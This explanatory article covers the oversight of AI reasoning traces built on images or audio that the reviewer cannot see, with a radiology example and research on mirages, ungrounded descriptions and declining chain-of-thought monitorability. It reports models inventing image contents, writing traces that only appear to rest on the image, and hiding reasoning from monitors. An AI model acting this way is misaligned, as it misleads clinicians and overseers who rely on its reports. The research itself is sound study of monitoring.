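# Overseeing AI reasoning that rests on images or audio the reviewer cannot check

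## Reviewing reasoning without the image or recording

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is called a *reasoning trace* or chain of thought, and a *monitor* is a person or another AI model that reads it to find errors and misconduct. Monitoring is easiest when the model has worked only with text, because the monitor can then go through a proof line by line or rerun a piece of code. But many models now also accept images (vision-language models) or recordings (audio-language models). Their traces describe what an image shows or how a voice sounds, and the monitor may have only those descriptions.

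The *source evidence* is the image, video or recording a trace is based on. A *perceptual claim* is a statement of what the source evidence shows or sounds like. A monitor without the source evidence cannot directly check a perceptual claim.

### A chest X-ray trace

Suppose a hospital runs a vision-language model on its chest X-rays, and for one patient the model writes this (the trace is invented):

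> There is a 9 mm nodule in the right upper lobe. Last year's report mentions no nodule, so this one is probably new. A new nodule of this size needs a closer look, so I recommend a CT scan.

A nodule is a small, roundish spot in the lung that is often harmless but sometimes an early cancer. A CT scan combines X-rays from many angles into detailed cross-sections.

The first sentence contains three perceptual claims: that there is a spot that counts as a nodule, that it is in the right upper lobe, and that it measures 9 mm. Each could be wrong while the others are right. The second sentence is about a document, so anyone with last year's report can check it quickly. The last two sentences are inferences. "Probably new" depends on the first two sentences and on the unstated assumption that last year's radiologist would have noticed a nodule and written it down. The recommendation adds a medical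 judgement about what to do with new nodules.

Real systems produce text with a similar structure. One prompt in *X-Ragent* (2026), a project on chest X-ray reasoning, instructs the model to describe the key findings first and then reason toward an answer. *CheXthought* (2026), a dataset of reasoning about chest X-rays, has separate headings for observations, uncertainty and comparison with earlier images.

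### Three questions about the same text

A reviewer of the nodule trace might want to know any of the following:

1. Did the model use the image?
2. Did it read the image correctly?
3. Does the conclusion follow from what the model wrote?

The answers can come apart. Here are four histories that could lie behind the trace, all ending in exactly the same words.

| What happened | Used the image? | Read it correctly? | Does the CT recommendation follow? |
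|---|---|---|---|
| The model picked out a real nodule and measured it properly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The model took the shadow of a nipple for a nodule | Yes | No | Yes |
| The model ignored the image and wrote a typical finding; the lung is clear | No | No | Yes |
| The model ignored the image, and the patient happens to have such a nodule | No | Right by luck | Yes |

A monitor that sees only the text receives the same input in all four cases, so it has to give the same verdict in each. It may have grounds for thinking one case is more likely than another, such as how often this model has been wrong before, but the text doesn't show which one occurred. If the trace had ended "so no follow-up is necessary", however, the monitor could object without opening the X-ray.

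It can be hard to tell from a trace whether the model used the image. In *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026) gave models maths problems in which the whole question was in the image. They then added a line of text hinting at a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor had picked B. For problems that a model got right more than half the time without the hint, they compared how often it chose the hinted answer with and without the hint. Most kinds of hint made models choose that answer more often, which meant that the text was overriding the image.

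A second model then acted as monitor. When the researchers told it that a hint might be present, it could often detect the hint's influence in the traces of models trained for long reasoning, because those models tend to mention the hint. When they asked it only whether the answer had come from the text or the image, it struggled with the same models, because their long, fluent traces worked the hint into what looked like a reading of the diagram. Models without that training wrote shorter traces, in which the influence was easier to detect because the reasoning contradicted the image. For one kind of hint, the researchers also tried GPT-5.4-mini as the monitor, and the scores were about the same. The second, harder task is the realistic one, because outside an experiment nobody tells the monitor which stray cue to look for.

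Phrases such as "I see" are no better as evidence, as the training of one real system shows. For *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis*, Myronenko, Yang and colleagues (2025) recorded radiologists thinking aloud while reading 100 X-rays. This was too little to train on, so they had a language model rewrite about 100,000 written hospital reports in the same first-person style. The language model worked only from the text of each report, not from the X-ray. In the paper's example, the original findings are five sentences about a chest tube, air and fluid around the right lung, an enlarged heart and a clear left side. The rewritten version adds that the windpipe appears open and that the collarbones and ribs appear normal, neither of which the original mentions.

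Myronenko and colleagues acknowledge that the extra wording can introduce noise. They trained their vision-language model on these texts together with the X-rays, then rewarded it for naming the right set of abnormalities in its final answer and penalized it for traces that were too short. The reward did not depend on whether each sentence in the trace was true. The finished model does get information from its images, since it scored higher than three earlier systems on five common abnormalities. But the phrase "I see" in its traces partly reflects the style of its training texts.

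A reviewer needs the image to check whether a model read it correctly. Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025), in *Journey Before Destination*, built a checking procedure in which a judge model has the image throughout. The judge splits a trace into steps, labels each one as perception or reasoning, and marks each perception step as faithful or unfaithful to the image. It does not mark reasoning steps this way, because the image contains nothing to check them against. The best judge's correlation with human raters was 0.93 for telling perception from reasoning but 0.69 for faithfulness, so checking the steps was harder than sorting them, even with the image available.

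The final answer is a poor guide to whether the steps before it are accurate. Uppaal and colleagues show traces that misdescribe the picture but still reach the right answer. They also found the reverse pattern on one test of visual perception, where the judge faulted only 8.4% of a small model's perception sentences but the model answered just 35% of the questions correctly. These were small models from 2025 and the percentages will have dated, but a judge still needs the picture to grade a perception step.

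A model that uses the image may still describe it inaccurately. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) tests models on pairs of images with several differences between them. It distinguishes a model that ignores the relevant region and guesses from one that attends to the right region but then writes an explanation that conflicts with it. GLM-4.5V, among the strongest models in the test, scored 92.5% on perceiving the differences and 58.3% on the faithfulness of its reasoning.

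Two radiologists tried Myronenko and colleagues' model on ten cases and rated its reasoning traces highly overall, but in one case the model had reported a tube that was not there. The radiologists could see the X-ray. Without it, they would have had little reason to object, since many patients have tubes.

A monitor with enough medical knowledge can still judge the inference from the text. It can assess whether a new 9 mm nodule warrants a CT scan. It can also detect that "last year's report mentions no nodule" does not establish that there was no nodule last year. *CheXthought* includes a separate item in its marking scheme for whether the reasoning supports the final findings.

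The verdict, though, is only that the recommendation is reasonable if there is a nodule as described. Logicians call an argument valid when its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound when the premises are also true. A text-only reviewer, meaning a monitor or judge without the source evidence, can assess validity but cannot confirm soundness. Even a valid argument may not be how the model reached its answer. Uppaal and colleagues point out that a model can go straight to an answer from learned associations and produce the steps afterwards as a justification.

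### Why monitors read reasoning traces

Interest in monitoring traces grew largely out of a worry about intent. Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues (*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, 2025) argued that models which "think" in human language give overseers an unusual chance to catch an intention to misbehave before they act on it. They called the method imperfect and warned that it might be fragile. Text is a fairly natural place to look for intent, because if a model plans in writing to deceive someone, a reviewer can recognise the plan from the trace alone. The reviewer cannot recognise a misread X-ray this way, because that requires comparing the trace with the image.

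Monitors also have to look for ordinary errors. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published its current position on 2 December 2026 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. It says developers cannot yet guarantee that AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) will behave as intended. A core safeguard is therefore a monitor that can stop an agent before it does harm. The monitor is typically a frontier model that reviews another frontier model's actions and the reasoning text in which it plans them. AISI's *Technical primer*, published the same day, defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is functioning as intended. Its list of things to detect begins with mistakes, a category that would include reporting a nodule that does not exist.

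AISI's main finding is that this safeguard is getting weaker. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), the technical report behind the post, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. One of these properties is models' need to write down their reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could, without writing out any working, solve maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested before it was about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of a trace when told to, although they still struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words. AISI still considers monitoring useful, above all where misbehaviour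 is hard to hide or requires long reasoning.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presented models' poor control over their reasoning traces as reassuring. By November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) had concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as developers scale them up. Better pretraining improves models' ability to reason without writing a trace, and both reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can increase a model's control over what it writes.

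These results concern reasoning that a model leaves out of its text or shapes on request. Perceptual claims leave a different gap, even when the model writes out its reasoning candidly and completely. A monitor can redo the steps of an equation solved in writing, but when a model is given an X-ray and reports "There is a 9 mm nodule in the right upper lobe," there are no written steps between the image and the claim to redo.

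### Why the evidence is missing

A reviewer usually lacks the original image or recording for ordinary reasons. The monitor may be a language model that accepts only text, or a hospital may have logged the reasoning trace but deleted its working copy of the X-ray. The upload may also have failed, so that the model never received an image. Models sometimes describe an image anyway, with full confidence, and such a description is called a *mirage*.

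Privacy rules can have the same effect. For instance, a hospital may be allowed to share a trace with the patient's name removed, but not the scan. Cost can also be an obstacle, since running a monitor over every image takes more computing than running it over a few paragraphs, and a radiologist's time is even more expensive. Finally, having the file doesn't help a reviewer who can't interpret it, such as someone who has never learned to read a chest X-ray.

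It matters which of these applies, because a hospital can hire a radiologist, pay for a monitor that accepts images, and sometimes arrange access under privacy rules, but it cannot bring back a deleted file. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (May 2026) names three uses of oversight: auditing models before deployment, monitoring them in use, and investigating incidents afterwards. Deletion affects investigations most, because an investigator may start months later, when the trace is still in the logs but the image or phone recording is gone.

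### Why radiology is a useful comparison

Medicine has long used written reports in place of images. A radiologist examines the scan and writes a report, and the doctor who ordered the scan often acts on the report alone. The report usually has separate sections for "findings", which describe what the image shows, and "impression", which gives the radiologist's interpretation. In the nodule trace, the 9 mm spot would go under findings, and the judgment that it is probably new would go under impression. Radiologists have also studied their own errors closely, including how mistakes get into reports and how an earlier report influences a later reader.

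AI researchers have begun to use radiology reports as stand-ins for images too. The grading prompt in *Teach-to-Reason* (2026) includes a chest X-ray question, the written report, the correct answer and a model's trace, but no image. Part of the grader's task is to decide whether the findings in the trace broadly match the report. But a report consists of someone else's claims about what they saw. If the radiologist missed a nodule that the model found, the grader could mark the model down for inventing it. The prompt also requires an acceptable trace to "read like reasoning based on image interpretation" rather than quotation from the report. This rewards a trace for sounding as if the model looked at the image, and Sánchez Villegas and colleagues give good reason to distrust that impression.

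The comparison has one large limit, which is that a second radiologist checking a colleague's report has the image. Given the nodule trace, that radiologist would open the X-ray and look at the right upper lobe. Radiology's figures on how often second readers catch errors therefore measure the effect of re-examining the image, which a text-only reviewer cannot do. A text-only reviewer is more like a doctor who receives the report and never sees the scan.

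## How AI models come to describe images wrongly

Suppose the sentence "There is a 9 mm nodule in the right upper lobe" is false. Several things could have gone wrong:

- The model used the X-ray but misread a detail. The nodule is real and measures 5 mm.
- The model filled in what is usual. Most nodules in its training reports were in the upper lobes, so it wrote "upper" with no support from this X-ray.
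- The model guessed from the question that the answer was a nodule, then wrote a description to match.
- The model never received an X-ray and described one anyway, which is a mirage.

A model that misreads an image starts from what the image shows, but in the other cases it relies on expectations learned from text instead. The boundaries between those other cases are blurry. Researchers tell the cases apart by changing or removing the image and checking whether the answer changes. A reviewer who can see only the text of one finished trace usually can't do that.

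### Misread and filled-in details

Most vision-language models join two parts. A vision encoder turns patches of the image into lists of numbers, and a language model uses those numbers and the question to write the text. If the encoder loses a fine detail, the language model cannot recover it. Uppaal and colleagues, reviewing earlier research, name weak encoders as one source of false descriptions. They think errors more often occur because the model gives the image too little weight and patterns learned from text override it.

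Models make many mistakes even when they are clearly working from the image. Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a hard question and answer about each of 540 images, with no other text to draw on. Human reviewers then corrected 42.8% of the answers. Some of those corrections may concern reasoning or wording, so the figure is not an exact rate of misreadings. Other models struggled with the same questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 31.6% correctly, compared with 64.6% of the original questions about the same images.

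To count false descriptions inside a trace, Uppaal and colleagues use their judge model, which sorts perception from reasoning and grades only the perception. Before grading, it writes its own detailed description of the picture, which helps it grade against what is there. The researchers pool the sentences from a whole test set and calculate:

unfaithful perception rate = unfaithful perception sentences ÷ all perception sentences

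The measure is coarse because it counts a whole sentence as unfaithful even when only one detail is wrong, such as the size of a 5 mm nodule that is real and in the right place.

The team also used the labels to repair traces. A detector model flagged the first unfaithful sentence, the original model rewrote it with an instruction to describe the image, and the reasoning continued from there. On one test, a small model's unfaithful rate fell from 8.4% to 1.7% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the detector, but only to 6.5% when the small model checked its own sentences. The small model could therefore often produce a correct description once another model had flagged the error, which suggests that the encoder had preserved the detail, though a fresh attempt may also be right by luck. Claude models served as both detector and final judge in this 2025 experiment, so the figures would not reveal any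 blind spot they share.

Filled-in details are harder to notice because they are often true. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026) asked two medical models whether a patient's liver was normal, but gave them a chest X-ray instead of the abdominal CT scan. One model replied that it could not tell from a chest X-ray. The other wrote that a chest X-ray gives no detailed view of the liver, but still reported that the liver appeared normal in size and shape. Most livers are normal, so that sentence would go unnoticed in most reports.

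### Answers guessed from the question

Some questions suggest their own answers. "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" implies that there is a fracture, and on a chest X-ray it is likely to be a broken rib. A model can choose that answer from the question alone and then add a plausible location.

Zafar and colleagues measured how much medical models depend on the image. They took 100 questions from each of four benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and ran each question three times, with its own image, with a blank grey image, and with an image from another question in the same benchmark. If a model relies on the image, its accuracy should drop and many of its answers should change when the image is blanked or swapped.

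One study compared three versions of a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The original had no extra medical training. The other two were trained by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to medical questions, one without images and one with them. The version trained with images had the highest accuracy, 58.8% against 56.5% for the original, but it changed its answer only 39.8% of the time when the image was swapped, down from 48.2%.

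The results on PMC-VQA, the benchmark whose training questions this version had practised on, show what it had learned.

| Accuracy on PMC-VQA | Right image | Blank image | Swapped image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50% | 29% | 25% |
| After training with images | 57% | 48% | 44% |

Training raised accuracy by 7 percentage points with the right image and by 19 with the wrong one. The model had evidently become much better at answering these questions without the relevant image, presumably by learning patterns in their wording and answer options. Rewarding correct answers makes this possible because the model earns the same reward whether it read the image or recognised a familiar kind of question. But this outcome isn't inevitable, since the version trained on text alone changed its answers after 50.0% of image swaps, slightly more often than the original model.

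Zafar and colleagues then looked at the written reasoning. They counted a response as making a visual claim if it used descriptive language such as "shows", "left" or "irregular" and added something that was not in the question. Between 68% and 74% of responses made such a claim, depending on the version. They called a response ungrounded if it made a visual claim and its answer stayed the same after the swap. Between 38% and 43% of all responses were ungrounded, though the abstract can be read as giving this as a share of the responses with visual claims. That share was 53% to 61%.

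"Ungrounded" is too strong a word for some of these cases. If the question is "Is there a fracture?" and neither X-ray shows one, a careful reader answers "no" both times. The test also compares only final answers, so a model could have described each image accurately and still given the same answer. The figures are better read as an upper estimate of how often the description played no part in the answer. They come from 400 questions and one small model family.

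Some newer systems can zoom in on part of an image while reasoning, which makes them appear to look more closely. In *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested two of them, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, by replacing the enlarged region with one from the wrong part of the picture. Accuracy barely changed, but it fell sharply when the researchers instead inserted mistakes into the written reasoning. The researchers blame training that rewarded the systems for zooming in, whether or not the close-up was useful. The experiment shows that a reasoning trace can include a close-up the answer hardly depends on. It doesn't show that the systems ignored the image, because they still had the full original.

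### Images that are not there

*Mirage*, a Stanford study from March 2026 by Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, removed the image altogether. It distinguishes a mirage from an ordinary hallucination, in which a model adds a false detail to something real, such as a non-existent tube on a real X-ray. In a mirage, the model invents the X-ray itself, though its answer may happen to be correct.

Their test, Phantom-0, has 200 open-ended questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories that range from medical scans to birds, circuit diagrams and paintings. The researchers sent the questions without any images and did not mention that the images were missing. GPT-5 then checked whether each reply mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty. The mirage rate is the percentage of replies that did neither.

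The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, all from 2025. On average they gave confident answers more than 60% of the time. A University of Virginia lesson plan on the study lists 90.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 86% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 81% for GPT-5.1. The grader looked for an admission rather than invented detail, so a short confident answer with no description would also count.

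Many replies contained invented detail. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas licence plate number, "BYR 3342", and counted exactly 98 people in a crowd. Asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. GPT-5 also wrote a complete chest X-ray report under the headings "Findings" and "Impression". A doctor who received only that report would have had no sign that anything was missing.

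Ordinary instructions made mirages more common. When Asadi and colleagues told the models to base their statements on "the visual evidence in the data", most of them produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. The models detected missing images more often in the companies' chat applications than when the researchers called them directly from software, but this advantage disappeared when the message included a line such as "Number of attachments: 1". A hospital's software could easily add such a line to a request whose image had failed to upload.

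The invented medical images also tended to show disease. The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from five kinds of non-existent image, including a chest X-ray, a brain scan and a photo of a mole, and repeated each request 200 times. Diseases together outnumbered "normal" and no diagnosis, although those two were among the most frequent single outcomes. Common diagnoses included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. This part of the study used one model, and the prompt both claimed that an image was attached and asked for a "final diagnosis", which may have encouraged the model to find something wrong. GPT-5's invented chest X-ray, by contrast, was normal.

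#### The mirage score

Asadi and colleagues also wanted to know how much of a model's benchmark performance depends on seeing the images. They defined:

mirage score = accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images × 100%

MicroVQA is a set of 1,042 multiple-choice questions about microscope images. GPT-5.1 answered 456 of them (43.8%) correctly without the images and 61.5% with them. Its mirage score is the ratio of the two, 43.8 ÷ 61.5, or about 71%.

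Four frontier models kept, on average, 70% to 80% of their accuracy on six benchmarks when the images were removed. Medical benchmarks were among the most affected. For every model on every benchmark, the accuracy without images was greater than the accuracy gained by adding them.

The mirage score is not corrected for chance, however. Picking at random among MicroVQA's five options would give about 20% accuracy, and so a mirage score of about 33% for a model that scores 61.5% with images. On yes/no questions, a model that gets 70% right with images and guesses at random without them would have a mirage score of 71%. A high score therefore shows that many questions can be answered without the image, but not that the model ignored an image it had. Asadi and colleagues say they do not claim that models never use images.

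The researchers also trained Qwen2.5, a 3-billion-parameter language model that accepts only text, on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the X-rays removed. On ReXVQA's private test questions, it beat every frontier model they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that were sometimes indistinguishable from the benchmark's own. The base model came out about nine months before the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have memorised the answers. It had learned patterns in how the questions and answer options were written. The result shows that a model can score well on the benchmark without seeing the X-rays. It can't be used to compare skill at reading X-rays, partly because the radiologists had not had 100,000 practice questions.

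GPT-5.1 was less accurate on all three benchmarks tested when Asadi and colleagues told it that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess than when they removed the image without telling it. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, it did better without the warning in 23 subjects, worse in 5 and equally well in 2. The researchers suggest that a model which behaves as though it has an image draws on hidden patterns that it does not use when openly guessing, but they describe this explanation as inference. The instruction to guess also asked the model to write down its reason, so the two conditions differed in more than one way.

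They then removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without its image. This left only 23% to 26% of each benchmark, and GPT-5.1, given the images, scored 15.4% on the remaining MicroVQA questions. Part of that drop comes from the filtering. If three models each guessed at random among five options, at least one would be right on about half the questions, so the filter also removes good questions that a model answered by luck. A score below the 20% expected from guessing suggests that many of the remaining questions are worded in a way that points to a wrong answer.

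Questions vary a great deal in how easily a model can guess the answer without the image. In June 2026, Singla and colleagues withheld the images from six open models. Accuracy on the original questions in their collection fell from between 40% and 69% to between 5% and 9%, and accuracy on the newly written ones was also in single figures. The models clearly needed the images to answer these questions. But a low score without images does not mean that a model admitted the images were missing, because a confident wrong answer lowers accuracy as much as a refusal does.

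### Why training allows mirages

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace mirages to the way developers train these models. Training usually scores a model on how much probability it gives to the correct answer, with a penalty called the loss. The best possible model that uses images has an average loss of H(A | Q, V), which is the uncertainty that remains about the answer A given both the question Q and the image V. The best possible model that ignores images has a loss of H(A | Q). The cost of never looking is the difference between them:

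H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

The right-hand side is the information that the image adds once the model has the question, and it can be small. Suppose the answer to "Is there a fracture?" is "no" for 95% of the X-rays in a training set, and the X-ray always determines the answer. The question alone leaves about 0.29 bits of uncertainty, which is the average penalty per question for a model that ignores the X-rays. If half the X-rays showed fractures, the penalty would be one bit. Training encourages the model to use the image in both cases, but only weakly in the first.

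A second gap is that each training question normally comes with its own image, so the loss does not reflect how the model responds to a blank or unrelated one. Ahmed and colleagues hypothesize that, when given such an image, the model behaves as if it had received the kind that usually accompanies the question. This could also explain why models lean toward reporting disease, since people tend to collect and ask about medical images that show something noteworthy.

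Their experiments support the idea that the missing examples matter. They retrained models on four versions of each question: one with the right image, one with a blank image, one with a wrong image of the same kind, and one with an image from another field. For the last three, the correct response was to decline. On 1,000 new questions in the same four versions, the models produced mirages for 45.0% to 88.2% of the blank or wrong images before retraining, and for 2.9% to 18.1% afterwards. Neither general training in refusing to answer nor teaching a model only to favour the right image over wrong ones had this effect.

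After retraining, mirages on blank images disappeared. Most of the remaining mirages involved a wrong image of the same kind as the right one, such as another patient's chest X-ray. These are a problem because the software that passes on a misfiled X-ray detects nothing abnormal about it. Retraining also made one model wrongly decline questions that came with the right image, at rates between 3.5% and 25% across four training runs.

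A detector outside the model can catch some mirages too. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) used a separate image-recognition model to measure how well the question matched the image, and withheld answers when the match was poor. Across 14 models, this reduced mirage rates from 57.3%–75.0% to 7.5%. The detector needs whatever image the model received, so it has to run before anyone deletes the file.

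### Mirage rates since 2025

Developers can reduce mirages, at least on particular tests. *Introducing GPT-5*, from August 2025, describes removing all the images from a set of questions about scientific charts. OpenAI's earlier model o3 still gave confident answers 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

| Published | Measured by | Models | Test | Mirage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | OpenAI | o3 | Chart questions, images removed | 86.7% |
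| August 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5, with reasoning | Chart questions, images removed | 9% |
| March 2026 | Asadi and colleagues | Frontier models of 2025 | Phantom-0, no images | Over 60% on average |
| June 2026 | Miah and colleagues | 14 models | Visual questions from ten fields | 57.3–75.0% |
| October 2026 | Ahmed and colleagues | Ten open models | Blank or wrong images | 45.0–88.2% |
| October 2026 | Ahmed and colleagues | The same models, retrained | Blank or wrong images | 2.9–18.1% |

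GPT-5's 9% seems inconsistent with the results from Phantom-0, which also tested GPT-5. The two tests used different questions, settings and graders, and any of these could explain much of the gap. A low rate on charts is therefore weak evidence of a low rate on chest X-rays. The recent October figures cover several models from 2024 and early 2025, such as Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. The table includes no frontier model from the second half of 2026, so it is better evidence of how the failure works than of how common it is now.

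### Signs of a mirage inside the model

All these tests compare what a model writes under different conditions. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked instead at activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text and images. They wanted to know whether they could tell from those numbers when a model that has an image answers as it would have without one.

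The researchers first needed examples of mirage-like and non-mirage answers. They had the model answer every question once with the image and once without it. If the two answers agreed and used similar words, they labelled the answer with the image mirage-like. If the model said it needed an image when it had none, they labelled the answer with the image non-mirage. They discarded unclear cases. These labels only approximate what the researchers wanted to measure, because the answers could also match when the model read the image properly but would have guessed right without it.

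They then had another model rephrase each question four times. Sometimes a small change of wording flipped the label, which gave them pairs of answers to almost the same question about the same image, one mirage-like and one not. They used these pairs to train probes, which are simple classifiers that try to predict the label from the activations. The pairing makes it harder for a probe to succeed just by recognising the topic.

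In the two models with usable results, Ovis2.5-2B and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, probes reading activations from the model's main internal pathway were right 57% to 75% of the time, depending on the benchmark, compared with 50% by chance. A classifier given only the text of the response was right 45% to 67% of the time. It did worse than the probe for each model and benchmark, though once by little more than a percentage point. The activations seem to carry some information that the text lacks, but far too little to rely on for a single X-ray.

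Another kind of probe, which used the difference between the model's activations with and without the image, reached 71% to 97%. Some of that success probably comes from the labels, which the researchers had assigned by comparing the same two runs. If the model's output without an image was that it couldn't see one, the probe may have detected only that refusal.

Ben-Levi and colleagues propose that mirages come in two forms. In one, the model answers from the text without using visual information. In the other, it builds something like a false image internally and answers from that. Their main evidence is that the probes worked best on VQA-RAD, a set of short radiology questions. There, 98% of the mirage-like answers were to questions that GPT-5-mini judged impossible to answer without the image, compared with 58% and 50% on the other two benchmarks. They reason that if the text offers little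 help, the model must be relying on an imagined picture.

The evidence is indirect, and one check went against the simplest version of the idea. Probes did not improve when the researchers trained them on only the questions that seemed to need an image. The researchers present the two forms as a hypothesis, which could be tested by altering the activations and seeing whether the mirages change. If they are right, removing giveaway wording from training questions would reduce the first form but not the second. Using a probe also requires access to the model's activations, which a developer has but someone reading a trace from a hospital's logs normally does not.

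## Claims about audio and recordings that are no longer kept

Audio-language models make perceptual claims about sound much as vision-language models make them about images. Suppose a clinic runs one on the recording of a phone call, and it writes this (again, the trace is invented):

> The patient says she stopped her blood pressure tablets in March. She sounds short of breath and pauses for about three seconds before answering. A second woman then gives the dose. An alarm is beeping in the background. The patient may be unwell, so someone should call her back today.

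A reviewer who lacks the recording may still have a transcript, which preserves some of these claims better than others.

| Kind of claim | Example | Can a plain transcript confirm it? |
|---|---|---|
| Words | She stopped the tablets in March | Yes, if the transcript is right |
| Speaker | A second woman gives the dose | Only if it labels the speakers correctly |
| Timing | A three-second pause | Only if it has time stamps |
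| Tone | She sounds short of breath | No |
| Background sound | An alarm is beeping | Usually not |

The advice to call back today rests mostly on the breathlessness, which is not in the transcript. If software wrote the transcript, its words are also perceptual claims.

### Reasoning about sounds that were not there

An audio-language model first converts a recording into lists of numbers, as a vision encoder does with an image. Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking with Sound*, point out that this usually happens only once. The conversion loses fine detail of pitch and timing, and the model cannot listen again. They asked five models to name the emotion in short clips of speech, the kind of judgment behind a claim like "she sounds upset". The models were right 45% to 52% of the time on clean clips, but only 12% to 30% on clips with added noise, echo, or altered pitch or speed.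 When the researchers let the models use tools such as noise suppression while reasoning, scores on the altered clips rose to between 41% and 52%. The altered clips evidently still contained much of the information, but the models had not been able to use it without the tools.

Mousavi, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models*, tested whether written reasoning depends on the recording at all. They used two open models, Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni, and three sets of multiple-choice questions. SAKURA covers animal sounds and speakers' gender, language and emotion. MMAR uses clips from real videos that mix speech, music and other sounds, and MMAU asks expert-level questions about similar material. The researchers altered the recordings in several ways:

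- They added noise, from barely noticeable to almost drowning out the original.
- They silenced between 20% and 100% of the clip.
- They added a quiet voice repeating a right or wrong answer.

A judge model then rated how similar the reasoning was before and after each change, from 1 (contradictory) to 5 (the same meaning). With the whole clip silenced, Audio Flamingo 3's reasoning on MMAU still scored 3.65, so on average it resembled what the model had written with the audio intact. Qwen2.5-Omni more often wrote that it could hear nothing, and scored 2.35 on the animal questions but 3.39 on MMAU, so its advantage depended heavily on the questions. These scores measure similarity, not the share of traces that described non-existent sounds, so they cannot be compared with the mirage rates for images.

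When the added voice repeated a wrong answer, Audio Flamingo 3's accuracy on animal sounds fell from about 75% to about 25%. A transcript would help a reviewer because it would include the planted words, though not the animal sounds.

Mousavi and colleagues also altered the reasoning while leaving the recording unchanged. They cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes, replaced it with filler text or paraphrased it, then had the model answer from the altered version. Paraphrasing had almost no effect on the answers, but the other changes often altered them. The answers therefore depended on the written reasoning, which itself depended only loosely on the sound. A reviewer who checks whether the answer follows from the written reasoning would find little wrong with such a model.

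#### Answering without listening

The wording of an audio question can reveal its answer, as with image questions. Foo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *All That Glitters Is Not Audio*, cite a question about the source of "the moo sound". They gave eight models the questions from three benchmarks with and without the recordings. Without the recordings, average accuracy fell from 68.6% to 44.6% on MMAU and from 56.5% to 34.2% on MMAR. Across the three benchmarks, the models kept 60% to 72% of their scores. Part of this is luck, as with the mirage score for images, since random guessing among four options would reach 44% of the MMAR score with audio.

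Foo and colleagues also cut each recording into fragments. Of the questions that a model could answer only with the audio, 3.0% to 4.2% needed the whole clip. That figure is probably too low, because a question counted as answerable from a fragment if the model got it right from any one of them. With five fragments and four answer options, random guessing would be right at least once 76% of the time.

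Some questions require listening. Accuracy on speech questions fell by about 25 to 28 percentage points without the recording. On *GlobeAudio* (2026), a multilingual test designed to depend on the audio, Qwen3-Omni-Flash's accuracy fell sharply, to 47.2%, when it had neither the recording nor a transcript.

Training can raise a model's scores on audio tests without making it much better at understanding audio. Chen, Chen and colleagues (*What Does LALM Post-training Learn?*, October 2026) trained two models with four common methods, then tested them with real recordings and with silence of the same length. In the case with the largest gain, reinforcement learning raised Qwen2-Audio's accuracy on the MMAU benchmark by 14.8 points with real audio and by 11.2 points with silence. When the researchers repeated the training with every recording replaced by silence, the model still improved by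 7.6 points on real recordings, about half the original gain.

The model partly learned how to take the test. The share of MMAU questions on which it gave an answer that was not among the options fell from 17.2% before training to 7.6% afterwards. When Chen and colleagues removed the options and had the models answer in their own words, most of the gains disappeared. Zafar and colleagues' medical image model had shown a similar pattern.

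### Scoring the reasoning as well as the answer

A score for the final answer cannot separate listening from guessing, so some researchers now grade the reasoning too. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Interspeech 2026 Audio Reasoning Challenge*, describe a competition that did this on MMAR's 1,000 questions. People had written out a correct line of reasoning for each question. Gemini 2.5 Pro turned each one into five yes-or-no criteria, and GPT-4o checked a contestant's trace against them:

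score = criteria met ÷ 5 if the answer is right, and 0 if it is wrong

In one example, the model has to estimate the depth of a well from the sound of a stone falling down it. The model put the delay at 2 to 2.5 seconds, halved the distance sound would travel in that time, and chose 200–300 metres. That was the right option, but the trace scored only 0.4. The actual delay was eight seconds, and the model had left out the time the stone spent falling.

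A reviewer without the recording could have noticed that the model's answer doesn't match its own formula. Sound travels at about 340 metres per second, so the formula gives 340 to 425 metres. The reviewer could also have objected to the formula, but could not have learned from the text that the delay was eight seconds.

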